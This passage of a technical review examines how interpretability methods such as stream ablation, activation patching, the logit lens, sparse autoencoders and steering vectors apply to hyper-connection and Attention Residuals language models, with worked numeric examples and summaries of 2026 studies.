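In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams and released it as the first open model of its kind. They compared its streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens, ignoring rotation and overall size. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups, and the streams within each group were similar. The groups were distinct by layer 12 and faded towards the last layer, where all four streams became alike.

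The team then applied activation patching to one stream at a time. They replaced a noun, verb or adjective in a prompt, copied one stream at one layer between the runs on the original and changed prompts, and measured the change in the output as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Patching streams 0 and 2 had more effect than patching streams 1 and 3. Most effects were small or faded with depth, but patching stream 2 still had a strong effect into the middle layers.

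For the main experiment, Peng and colleagues set two streams, i and j, to zero at one layer and measured the damage D(i, j), the average KL divergence from the intact model's output. They then restored stream i to its original value while j stayed at zero, which left the damage D(j). The recovery is

recovery = 1 − D(j) / D(i, j)

If zeroing both streams gives a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one brings it down to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. The team fixed all read, write and mixing weights at their values from the intact run, so the model couldn't redirect information around the missing stream.

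The table shows the recovery in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Left at zero | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 0 | | 58.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 |
| Stream 1 | 84.4 | | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Stream 2 | 80.6 | 58.5 | | 71.5 |
| Stream 3 | 71.1 | 66.6 | 72.8 | |

When streams 0 and 1 are both set to zero, restoring stream 0 alone undoes 84.4% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 alone undoes only 58.7%. Streams can also have similar representations without being interchangeable. Peng and colleagues found the representations of streams 1 and 3 relatively similar, but when both streams are set to zero, restoring stream 1 alone undoes 66.6% of the damage and restoring stream 3 alone undoes 82.4%.

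Most of this inequality involves stream 1. The two recovery figures differ by 16 to 26 points in the three pairs that include it, but by only 1 to 6 points in the other three. The model seems to have one weak stream and three of roughly equal importance.

Peng and colleagues interpret the high recovery for streams 0 and 2, in both directions, as redundancy. But restoring one stream after removing both is the same as removing only the other, so the figure only compares the damage from losing one stream with the damage from losing both. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, losing both does four times the damage of losing one. Restoring either then recovers 75%, even if neither can replace the other.

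By this rough calculation, all six pairs are close to what simple addition would produce, and only streams 0 and 2 recover slightly more. Zeroing a whole stream is a large change, so the approximation may be poor, but the table alone isn't good evidence that one stream can replace another.

The experiment also provides little evidence about facts. The model passed the check for knowing the answer on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts (0.3%), so the team measured changes in the whole output distribution instead of accuracy. A stream that matters by this measure might carry grammar, topic or anything else that affects the next token.

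### One dominant stream in small models

Alimaskina and colleagues found a more lopsided pattern in models with 120 and 360 million parameters. In the smaller model, one of four streams supplied most of the input to nearly every sublayer and received most of the output. Its norm also grew much larger than those of the other streams. They suggest a feedback loop in which a stream with a small early advantage receives more output, grows, and then contributes more to later inputs. The imbalance also appeared in models with 2, 8 and 16 streams, and was worst with 2 and milder with 16.

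To see what the streams contained, the team trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes all four streams with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each stream, and the team assigned it to the stream where its vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features were assigned to the dominant stream.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Unless the streams are first rescaled to the same size, a larger stream needs longer vectors to represent the same feature. The method also assigns each feature entirely to one stream, so if every feature were present in all four streams but slightly stronger in one, the method would still assign every feature to that stream.

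Alimaskina and colleagues also gave the streams different starting points by multiplying each copy of the embedding by its own learned scales. The norms became more even, and perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65 in the smaller model. Loss fell by 0.022, far more than the standard deviation of 0.0009 across five random seeds. The imbalance therefore seems to come partly from starting with identical streams, and it may make the model slightly worse.

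### Two streams at a time in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 25,000 times as many as the smaller model above. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, recorded how it uses its four streams. (They work at Huawei and are not the Tencent group behind the replication study.) They calculated an effective number of streams for each sublayer from the shares p_1 to p_4 of the total read or write weight:

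effective number = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + p_4²)

Equal shares give 4, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

At any one sublayer, most tokens have the same main stream, but that stream changes with depth. Stream 0 or 1 has the largest read weight in 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 does in 36 of the 42 sublayers in layers 22 to 42. The main streams for reading and writing differ at 38% of sublayers.

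The streams also point in different directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.40 after the first layer. 机器之心's *DeepSeek mHC多流残差坍塌失效了？* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology press, summarises the study under a title that roughly means "Has stream collapse in DeepSeek's mHC stopped applying?" At least in this model, the streams do not collapse onto one stream throughout the network.

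Using only two of the four streams at a time doesn't necessarily waste capacity. If every sublayer wrote to all four equally, they would remain copies of one another, so they can differ only if sublayers favour some over others. A stronger sign of waste would be the same stream dominating everywhere, as in the small models, or all four carrying nearly the same vector.

*TPHC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the second problem in ordinary mHC. Its analysis suggests that the streams drift towards a common direction because each sublayer writes the same output to all of them. When groups of heads or neurons wrote their outputs separately, as in grouped hyper-connections, the streams stayed less alike. This also lowered the validation loss of a 1.1-billion-parameter model by 0.7% to 1.0%. It is unknown why DeepSeek's streams stay distinct without this change.

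Zhao and colleagues then changed the trained model's routing without retraining it. In some tests, they kept only the largest two or three read or write weights for each token at every sublayer and scaled them up to preserve the total. In others, they changed the mixing between streams.

| Change | Perplexity | Average score on six benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest read weights kept | +2.4% | −0.38 |
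| Three largest write weights kept | +2.7% | −0.05 |
| Two largest read weights kept | +12.1% | −2.92 |
| Two largest write weights kept | +14.0% | −6.59 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | +1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | +41.4% | |
| No mixing anywhere | +42.3% | −3.28 |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | +0.2% | −0.25 |

The model can largely do without the weakest connection at each sublayer, but it needs the third strongest. The effective number of about two therefore understates how many streams a sublayer uses. Since the weakest stream changes from one sublayer to the next, these results don't mean that DeepSeek could remove one stream from the whole network.

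Keeping only two write weights lowered the GSM8K score from 95.8 to 58.2 but left the MMLU score unchanged at 85.4. Perhaps the weaker write connections carry intermediate results that calculations need. Small errors may also build up over a written-out GSM8K solution but not in a multiple-choice MMLU answer. Testing the same arithmetic in a multiple-choice format would help separate these explanations.

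### Why do the streams hardly mix?

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each stream takes on average about 9% of its content from the other streams at each mixing step in the first half of the model, and about 2% in the second half. At the second-half rate, only about 47% of a stream's original content would stay in that stream throughout 42 steps. But removing the mixing in the second half barely harms the model.

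Removing the early mixing seriously damages the model, but replacing its per-token weights with fixed averages does almost no harm.

A model trained without mixing might not need it. Alimaskina and colleagues trained models with the mixing matrix fixed at the identity in five out of every six layers. Perplexity improved from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and was almost unchanged in the larger one. On a different set of web text, the smaller model improved by 6% but the larger one got 8% worse, so the effect on unfamiliar text is unclear.

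Liu and colleagues also found near-identity mixing in three versions of mHC with 0.75 billion parameters. The trained mixing matrices typically kept at least 90% of each stream. The similarity between streams changed through the network in almost the same way as in a model without mixing.

Many models start training with their streams kept apart, so finding the streams separate afterwards doesn't show that the models learned to separate them. mHC-lite starts with a score of 0 for leaving the four streams in place and −8 for each of the 23 other orders. Softmax turns these scores into a weight of 99.2% for the first option and about 0.03% for each of the others. The gradient for each score is proportional to its weight, so training initially has little influence on the other 23 options. When *cmHC* started training near a different reordering of the streams, the mixing stayed near that reordering.

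Zhao and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in DeepSeek's model. Its late layers may gain little from mixing the streams, or the Sinkhorn–Knopp step may pass on too little of the gradient for training to increase the mixing. Examining the finished model can't determine which explanation is right.

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that training sometimes favours separate streams in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*. They added parallel streams to OLMo-2, a model trained with a single residual stream, and trained only the new routing. In one version, every mixing step began as a plain average of all four streams. Training moved some later sublayers, including attention in layer 13, to near-identity mixing, which the starting values can't explain.

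In another version, fixing the mixing at the identity lowered the test loss for every number of streams from 2 to 16, including from 1.35 to 1.33 with four streams. However, OLMo-2's sublayers were originally trained with an ordinary residual stream, so mixing may disturb them in ways it wouldn't disturb a model trained with several streams from the start.

### A model without a clear dominant stream

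Oldenburg and colleagues found little evidence of a dominant stream in their fine-tuned models. They disabled one stream at a time and measured how much the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers changed. The prompts tested subject–verb agreement, capital cities, common phrases and identifying which of two people in a sentence was the recipient. The most important stream depended on the type of prompt.

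The more even use of streams was partly built in, so it is weak evidence that the streams were beginning to specialise. In most versions, successive sublayers read different streams in turn at the start of training, so no stream could gain an early advantage by being the only one in use. The small models with a dominant stream did not have this rotation.

The team also applied the logit lens to each stream separately. On prompts where the model gave one answer a high probability, the predictions were much the same across streams, with no sign of specialisation.

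The logit lens can miss differences between streams. Suppose two streams hold (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the model averages them after the last layer to get (3, 0). If the first number determines the predicted token, both streams give the same prediction. The second number cancels in the average, but an earlier sublayer that reads only one stream can still use it. In designs that average or add the streams at the end, information stored only in their differences reaches the output only if a sublayer reads it and writes a result that doesn't cancel.

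### Giving streams different jobs

In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) assigned different training objectives to different streams. They added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a model that turns text into vectors for tasks such as search, and trained it to find passages that answer a question. One objective was lexical matching, which compares the words in the question and the passage, and the other was semantic matching, which compares their meanings.

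In the specialised version, the lexical objective used the final vectors of half the streams and the semantic objective used the other half. In the control version, both objectives used the average of all the streams. Everything else was the same, including the number of parameters.

Specialisation improved search results at both model sizes. With four streams, the average nDCG@10 score on 13 datasets rose from 0.441 to 0.453 in the smaller model and from 0.457 to 0.475 in the larger one. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. In the smaller model, the improvement was about five times the standard deviation between two training runs.

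The smaller model improved on nine datasets and got worse on four. On those four, a model trained only on lexical matching had beaten one trained only on semantic matching. The combined score gave semantic matching 90% of the weight, so specialisation may have helped most where that weighting was already suitable. But the average also improved with every other weighting the team tried, including lexical matching alone.

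Most of the network changed little. The streams separated only in the last layers, where cosine similarity was about 0.26 between streams with different objectives and about 0.99 between streams with the same objective. The control's streams stayed highly similar throughout. In the specialised model's last layers, feed-forward sublayers read mainly from the lexical streams and wrote mainly to the semantic ones.

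Mixing also decreased in the specialised model's last layers. With four streams, each stream initially kept about 48% of itself at each step, and this rose to about 80%. It stayed near 48% in the control, where the streams shared one job. When Agarwal and colleagues retrained both versions without mixing, specialisation still improved the score by 0.013, compared with 0.012 with mixing. The benefit must therefore come from how sublayers read from and write to the streams.

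CKA stayed close to 1 despite the separation, possibly because it subtracts the average vector before comparing streams, while the team's cosine similarity compared those averages. The streams may therefore differ partly by a constant vector that carries no information about the text. CKA also ignores rotation, so the streams that Peng and colleagues found similar may still point in quite different directions.

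Streams can become different without separate objectives, as those in DeepSeek-V4-Flash did while training on a shared objective. But their differences follow depth and don't match any known division by subject or skill. Agarwal and colleagues knew what each group of streams was for because they had assigned its purpose, and even then the groups separated only near the output. The streams in their control had little chance to develop roles on their own, because the control started from a single-stream model and trained on only 90,000 question–passage pairs.

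One could test directly for natural specialisation by removing each of DeepSeek's four streams in turn over a range of layers and comparing the effects on factual recall, arithmetic and grammar. If different streams mattered for different tasks, that would be the first good evidence that a large model divides its abilities among streams without separate training objectives. A single stream that mattered most for all three tasks would instead owe its importance to general use.

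## How does per-layer access change the search for a capability?

An AttnRes model has no single vector that holds everything it has computed about a token so far, so researchers trying to locate a fact or skill must choose which vector to read or replace, and different choices can give different answers. But they can also inspect a learned weight on every link between an earlier output and a later sublayer, which a standard transformer doesn't have. Most claims about locating capabilities in these models are derived from the models' equations, because very few experiments exist.

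### Finding a fact in a standard transformer

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save all the activations. They then add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. They repeat the noisy run many times, restoring one activation to its saved value in each run, and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. In GPT-2 XL, feed-forward sublayers in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts there.

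A common measure of the effect, used for example in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of small transformers that classify elliptic curves, is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit. If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

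The layer to which a fact is traced can depend on the prompt's wording. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle in Seattle, two phrasings gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few hand-picked prompts, and if many layers have similar effects, a small difference can decide which one ranks highest. Still, a single trace is weak evidence that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

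Causal tracing and the logit lens can also point to different layers, because tracing finds activations that the answer depends on, while the lens finds the depth at which the answer becomes readable. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", causal tracing pointed to layer 7, but the logit lens first showed a related token, "Cape", among the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42.

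Recent work often looks for individual neurons and the connections between them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find the neurons that matter for a task, and about 100 of them were enough to control subject–verb agreement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts modules raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most of the influence at any moment comes from a small minority of neurons.

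All these methods rely on the residual stream. In a standard transformer, everything after layer 20 depends on the streams at layer 20, one per token, so researchers know to look in those streams.

### Which vector should the logit lens decode?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the logit lens as softmax(Norm(h_l) W_U), where h_l is the stream after layer l and W_U is the unembedding. In a standard transformer, the next sublayer reads h_l, and the model would unembed the same h_l if it stopped there. AttnRes separates these two inputs, because the next sublayer reads a mixture chosen by its own pseudo-query, while the last read before the unembedding uses a different one, the output query.

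That leaves at least three candidates for h_l. Take three invented sources, (4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 2), whose entries are, in order, the logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin".

| Vector decoded | Weights | Result | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the sources | 1, 1, 1 | (4, 3, 2) | Paris |
| Input to the next sublayer | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (0.8, 1.8, 0.4) | Rome |
| Sources weighted by the output query | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | (0.4, 0.6, 1.4) | Berlin |

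The plain sum is easy to compute, but no part of a Full AttnRes model uses it, so it is hard to justify. The sublayer's input is the right choice for studying what information that sublayer receives. The output query's mixture comes closest to the lens's original purpose, which was to estimate what the model would predict if it ended at that point.

The output query's mixture also behaves much like a residual stream. Let s_i be the output query's score for source i, and keep the total

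u_l = e^(s_0) v_0 + e^(s_1) v_1 + … + e^(s_(l-1)) v_(l-1)

Each new sublayer output adds a term to u and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. After the last sublayer, u points in the same direction as the model's final vector, because softmax only divides every term by the same number, and the final normalisation cancels that division. Full AttnRes therefore still has a vector that builds up step by step to the prediction, but no sublayer reads it. In Block AttnRes, u builds up exactly this way only at block boundaries, because each new output changes the score of the whole unfinished block.

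The lens may also work less well in AttnRes models, because it assumes that every layer represents information in the coordinates that the unembedding uses. In a standard transformer, each output reaches the unembedding with weight 1, so training should push outputs to be readable there, or at least harmless. It should push much less on a sublayer that has almost no weight in the last read. Running the lens on two models that differ only in their residual connections would test this conjecture.

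Existing software could choose a vector without anyone noticing. In the reference code from *Attention Residuals*, each layer returns the finished block sums and the partial sum of the current block. A tool that expects one vector per layer might use the partial sum, which restarts with each block and so contains only one layer's outputs just after a boundary. AI agents that study models through ready-made lens and patching functions, like those in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), would have the same problem.

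### Splitting a prediction into contributions

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to a token's logit. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the influence of an attention head's output a into two parts:

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

The first term is the direct effect. In the second term, R(a) is everything the later computation adds to the stream. In the elliptic-curve study, the direct contribution of the second layer's feed-forward sublayer was on average 3.2 times that of the first layer's and 7.5 times that of a single attention head.

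With AttnRes, the final vector is a weighted sum of sources, β_0 v_0 + β_1 v_1 + …, so each logit is still an exact sum of contributions from the sources. Source i contributes β_i (u · v_i) / r to a token's logit, where u is the token's unembedding vector and r is the number the final normalisation divides by. Block AttnRes allows an equally fine split, because all outputs in a block share one β and researchers can record each output before the model adds it to the block's sum.

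But this calculation leaves out the fact that the weights depend on the sources. Suppose the first entry of a vector is the logit for "Paris", the second is the logit for "Rome", and the third affects neither. The two sources are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), and the output query is (0, 0, 1). The weights are then 0.77 and 0.23, the final vector is (1.55, 0.23, 1.55), and the model predicts "Paris". If the first source were (2, 0, −2) instead, the weights would swap, the final vector would be (0.45, 0.77, −0.45), and the model would predict "Rome". Adding the sources without weights gives (2, 1, 2) in the first case and (2, 1, −2) in the second, and both predict "Paris".

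In this example, the third entry determines the answer, even though direct attribution gives it a contribution of zero. To measure the full direct effect, a researcher has to recompute the weights after changing a source. For small changes, Su's gradient formula already includes the change in weights.

### Patching one link at a time

Patching a layer's input tests much less in AttnRes than in a standard transformer. In a standard model, if replacing one token's stream at layer 20 with its value from another prompt changes nothing, then no later layer needs whatever differs between the two prompts at that token. Replacing the input of one AttnRes sublayer affects only that sublayer's output, because later sublayers still read the original sources, so a null result is evidence about that sublayer alone.

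To reproduce the standard test, researchers would have to replace every source available at the depth being tested. This is practical in Kimi K3, where a read involves at most nine vectors. It is easier still with hyper-connections, because their streams (usually four) together contain everything later sublayers can read.

Researchers can also patch a single source, either for every later sublayer that reads it or for just one. Patching for one sublayer is also possible in standard transformers. Researchers subtract the source's old output from that sublayer's input and add the new one, so other sublayers' inputs change only through the patched sublayer's output. Csordás and colleagues used a subtraction of this kind to measure direct effects between layers. AttnRes adds a learned weight to the link between the source and the sublayer, so researchers can change the weight and the content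 separately.

For example, a sublayer with the pseudo-query (1, 0) reads the sources (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3) with weights of 0.53, 0.13 and 0.35. In a second prompt, the first source is (0, 2), and the weights change to 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58.

| Taken from the second prompt | Sublayer input |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (2.09, 1.17) |
| Content of the first source | (1.04, 2.22) |
| Weights | (2.15, 1.94) |
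| Both | (1.73, 2.36) |

Replacing only the content changes the input's direction more than replacing both the content and its weight, because the full replacement also gives the new vector a lower weight. On a real task, this comparison could show whether a sublayer makes errors because a source contains different information or because the sublayer reads from a different source.

Block models have a manageable number of links. K3's 93 layers and eight blocks imply that it computes about 1,000 routing weights per token, compared with more than 17,000 with Full AttnRes. The grid in *PatchLens* has one cell per token and layer, with arrows tracing the stream forward. A similar display would need many more arrows to show the links in a block model.

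The virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues, which show how strongly two components connect, also need a correction. In AttnRes, researchers must multiply them by the routing weight, which varies by token. Researchers can tell from the parameters alone which connections are possible, but they must run the model to measure how strong those connections are on a given text. Tracing circuits between neurons also requires accounting for routing. If researchers hold the routing weights fixed while computing gradients, they capture the information that passes between neurons but miss any neuron that works by changing where a later sublayer reads.

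### Does removing a source amplify the others?

Javadov's ablation removes a source and rescales the remaining weights. The sublayer's normalisation of its input amplifies the other sources, and would do so even without the rescaling.

If a sublayer receives the sources (4, 0) and (0, 2) with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, its input is (3, 0.5), which normalises to (1.39, 0.23). Removing the first source leaves (0, 0.5), or (0, 2) if the remaining weight is rescaled to 1, and both normalise to (0, 1.41). The second source now reaches the sublayer six times as strongly, so any change in the answer could come from that increase or from the missing source.

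Standard transformers usually have a milder form of the same problem, because removing one output among dozens tends to change the total only a little. In contrast, early AttnRes sublayers may have just two sources, and one of them can have most of the weight.

Two tests can separate the two effects. One test divides by the original number, 2.15 in the example, which gives the sublayer (0, 0.23). This removes the first source and leaves the second at its old strength, but the input is now much shorter than any the sublayer received in training. The other test replaces the source with its average over many texts and keeps the routing weights fixed. This removes what is specific to the prompt while keeping the input close to its normal size. If a source matters under both tests, amplification is an unlikely explanation.

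### What a block sum hides

A routing weight in Block AttnRes applies to a whole block, so it can't show which output in the block a later sublayer uses. In K3, even a perfectly reliable routing weight could only narrow the search for a capability to an eighth of the network.

Later sublayers can't access the individual outputs, but researchers can record, patch or remove each one before the model sums them. Locating a capability within a block is therefore much like locating one in a standard transformer, including the difficulty that outputs can cancel. If two sublayers in a block write (5, 0) and (−5, 1), later blocks receive only the sum, (0, 1), and the routing weights don't show that the individual outputs were larger.

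The shared weight introduces a complication that standard transformers don't have. If a researcher removes (5, 0) from that block, its sum becomes (−5, 1). For a reader with the pseudo-query (1, 0), the block's score falls from 0 to −1.39, which cuts its weight relative to every other source to a quarter of what it was. The reader then also receives less of everything else in the block. A sublayer could look essential for a fact that a neighbour in the same block supplies, only because removing it makes later sublayers give the block less weight. Repeating the test with the routing weights held at their original values would reveal this.

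### Where to train a sparse autoencoder

In a standard model, researchers typically pick a layer and train the autoencoder on the residual stream there. The interpretability company Goodfire did this at layer 19 of a Llama 3 model. The resulting dictionary describes what is available to all later layers at that depth. AttnRes has no equivalent vector, so the choice depends on the question:

- A sublayer's input shows what that sublayer receives, but other sublayers receive different mixtures and would need dictionaries of their own.
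- A finished block sum never changes, so one dictionary per block serves all later readers. K3 would need eight, though each would have to describe the combined output of about 23 sublayers.
- Individual sublayer outputs are the most specific, but K3 has 186 of them.

A crosscoder trained on all the sources at once, like the one Alimaskina and colleagues used for parallel streams, could find features that appear in several blocks.

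Block sums have an attraction that residual streams lack, which is that features can be linked directly to routing. Suppose an autoencoder describes a block sum as a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …, where each d is the direction of a feature and each a is its strength. Leaving out the reconstruction error and any constant term, the score that a reader with pseudo-query w gives the block is

s = (a_1 (w · d_1) + a_2 (w · d_2) + …) / RMS

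where RMS is the root mean square of the block sum's entries. The products w · d show from the parameters which features attract the reader and which repel it. If a feature for French place names had a large positive product with the pseudo-query of one late attention sublayer, that would suggest an experiment to run there.

Reconstruction errors could do more damage than usual. An error that shifts a source's score by 0.5 changes its weight relative to the others by a factor of 1.65. K3's pseudo-queries cover only a small part of the vector space, so an autoencoder trained only to reproduce the whole vector could have a low average error but still be inaccurate in the few directions that control routing. Developers should also check whether the reconstructed sources produce the original routing weights.

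Separate sources may reduce duplication among autoencoders trained on different layers. In a standard transformer, the streams at neighbouring layers share most of their content, so autoencoders trained on each of them learn many of the same features. *ReSAE* (2026) uses a linear formula to predict a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then trains the later layer's autoencoder only on the prediction error. In the original AttnRes, different block sums contain different outputs, so some of this overlap never arises, but it remains in versions whose sources are running totals.

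### What researchers have tried on Kimi K3

No published work seems to have applied causal tracing, activation patching between prompts, or sparse autoencoders to K3 or any other AttnRes model. K3's parameters have been public only since late July 2026. Size alone doesn't explain the lack of autoencoders, since Goodfire collected 3 billion activations overnight from an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking.

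*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It multiplies the stream at layer l by a matrix J_l, then applies the unembedding. J_l is the average rate at which small changes to the stream at layer l alter the final streams of the same and later tokens, estimated from 1,000 texts. Multiplying by J_l corrects for the different coordinates that layers use.

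In a standard transformer, one matrix per layer is enough because all earlier outputs arrive in the same sum and later layers treat them alike. With AttnRes, later sublayers can weight two sources differently, so each source needs its own matrix. A matrix for a sublayer's input would miss everything that later sublayers read directly from the sources.

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, fitted Jacobian lenses to K3 and Qwen3.5-9B. It asked K3 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on either a sum or citrus fruit. K3 wrote the same sentence both times. The lens's top ten tokens included number words and digits at 9 of 10 positions in the sum run and citrus words at 8 of 10 in the citrus run, and neither group appeared in the other run. When K3 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the lens output before K3 wrote them.

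The absence of crossover in the copying test is good evidence that the lens picks up something real. The headline result, that all 20 word lists for K3 produced a match, is much weaker evidence because Fireworks AI chose those lists by looking at K3's readouts. It also fitted the lens on only 14 passages, which still took 592 GPU-hours. The most important problem for locating a capability is that Fireworks AI doesn't specify which of K3's vectors it treated as the state at each layer. The readouts cover only the current block if it used the partial block sum, or show what one sublayer received if it used that sublayer's input. The study also changed nothing inside the model, so it doesn't show whether K3 used the information.

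Researchers who study neurons don't have to choose which vector to read, because AttnRes leaves the inside of the feed-forward module unchanged. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and reports similar results for K3. If that holds up, researchers can start looking for a capability in K3 much as they would in a standard transformer, by finding the neurons that respond to it. To follow a neuron's output into later blocks, they would need the routing weights.

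## What happens to an edit when layers read selectively?

In an AttnRes model, an edit to a source affects later sublayers only to the extent that they read that source, and the edit can also change how much they read it. In a standard transformer, every later sublayer receives every earlier output with a fixed weight of 1. Most of what follows comes from the equations. Nobody seems to have published a steering experiment, a fact edit or an unlearning study on a true AttnRes model. Hyper-connection models have a steering tool and a study of weight edits, but apparently no fact edit or unlearning study.

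### How far a steering vector travels

If a researcher adds a steering vector c to the residual stream of a standard model just before sublayer 20, the inputs of sublayer 20 and every later sublayer include c in full.

In AttnRes, the effect of adding c depends on where the researcher adds it. As with patching, a change to the input of sublayer 20 affects later sublayers only by changing what sublayer 20 writes. Steering code that adds a vector to "the hidden state at layer 10" could therefore make a much narrower change than it does in a standard transformer, without raising an error.

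If c is added to a source and the routing weights don't change, each sublayer that reads the source receives c multiplied by the weight it gives that source. A sublayer with a weight of 0.1, for example, receives a tenth of c. Given the average weights in *Attention Residuals*, the next sublayer would usually receive the largest share of an edit to one sublayer's output, while sublayers throughout the network would receive some of an edit to the embedding.

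A researcher can imitate ordinary steering by adding a steering vector c to every source available at sublayer 20. That sublayer's weights over the sources sum to 1, so its input changes by exactly c. A later sublayer that gives 30% of its weight to newer outputs receives 0.7c from the edited sources, plus its weighted share of any changes the edit caused in the newer outputs.

Delta AttnRes keeps the ordinary stream, so a change to a sublayer's output always reaches later layers with a weight of at least 1. With running totals as sources, a vector added to a single stored total would reach deep layers at about a fifth of its strength or less, given the low routing weights that Luo and colleagues found there. A change to a sublayer's output would arrive more strongly, because it enters every later total and the weights on those totals add up.

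### An edit can change its own routing weight

The routing weights do change, because each source also serves as its own key. Let v be the source, α its old weight, α′ its new weight, and m the weighted average of the other sources. Changing v to v + c changes the reader's input by

α′c + (α′ − α)(v − m)

The term α′c is the steering vector multiplied by the new weight. The rest is a side effect, in which the reader gets more of what the source already contained and less of the other sources, or the reverse. Su's gradient formula splits the effect of a small change into the same two parts.

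An edit's side effect can be larger than its intended effect. In this invented example, a reader with the pseudo-query (1, 0) has two sources, (0, 3) and (4, 0). The researcher adds (3, 0) to the first source to increase the first entry of the reader's input. The last row shows the opposite edit.

| Vector added | Edited source | Its routing weight | Reader's input | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
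| None | (0, 3) | 0.20 | (3.22, 0.59) | (1.39, 0.25) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 3) | 0.40 | (3.60, 1.19) | (1.34, 0.44) |
| (−3, 0) | (−3, 3) | 0.08 | (3.43, 0.25) | (1.41, 0.10) |

Adding the vector (3, 0) lowers the first entry after normalisation and subtracting it raises that entry, the reverse of what the researcher wanted. The vector lies along the pseudo-query, so adding it doubles the source's weight, and the reader gets more of the 3 in the source's second entry and less of (4, 0). In a standard transformer, the same edit would change the input from (4, 3) to (7, 3) and raise the normalised first entry from 1.13 to 1.30.

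A reversal like this requires a steering vector with a large component along the reader's pseudo-query. Such vectors may be uncommon, since a random vector in Kimi K3 would have at most about 2.6% of its squared length in the subspace that the pseudo-queries span. But steering vectors aren't random, and nobody has measured how much they overlap with pseudo-queries.

Adding a vector to a source affects routing even if the vector is perpendicular to the pseudo-query, because it makes the source longer and key normalisation then shrinks the rest of the source. If the vector is also perpendicular to the source and equally long, the source's score moves 29% closer to zero. A score of 2 falls to 1.41, which cuts the source's weight relative to the others by 44%, while a score of −2 rises to −1.41, which increases the relative weight by 80%.

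Researchers can avoid these side effects by running the unedited model on the same text and using its routing weights in the edited run. This doubles the computation, and it doesn't work for someone who wants to change the parameters and then use the model normally.

In Block AttnRes, an edited output reaches the rest of its own block through the partial sum and later blocks through the finished sum. A vector added to the finished sum doesn't reach the rest of the block. Editing an output, like removing one, can also change how strongly later sublayers read the rest of its block, but the change in weight should usually be smaller than in Full AttnRes. If a block sums 23 uncorrelated outputs of equal length, adding a perpendicular vector as long as one of them shrinks the block's scores by 2%, compared with 29% when the same vector is added to a single output in Full AttnRes.

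### Steering with parallel streams

With hyper-connections, researchers have to decide which streams to edit. If they add the same vector c to all of them, mHC's mixing leaves c unchanged, and each later sublayer receives c multiplied by the sum of its read weights. Editing every stream this way is the closest equivalent to steering a standard model.

A vector added to one stream spreads to other streams only through mixing. If two streams each keep 0.75 of themselves and take 0.25 of the other at every step, 0.625 of the vector remains in its original stream after two steps and 0.375 has moved to the other. The choice of stream also matters, because Peng and colleagues found that streams differ in importance when they removed and restored them.

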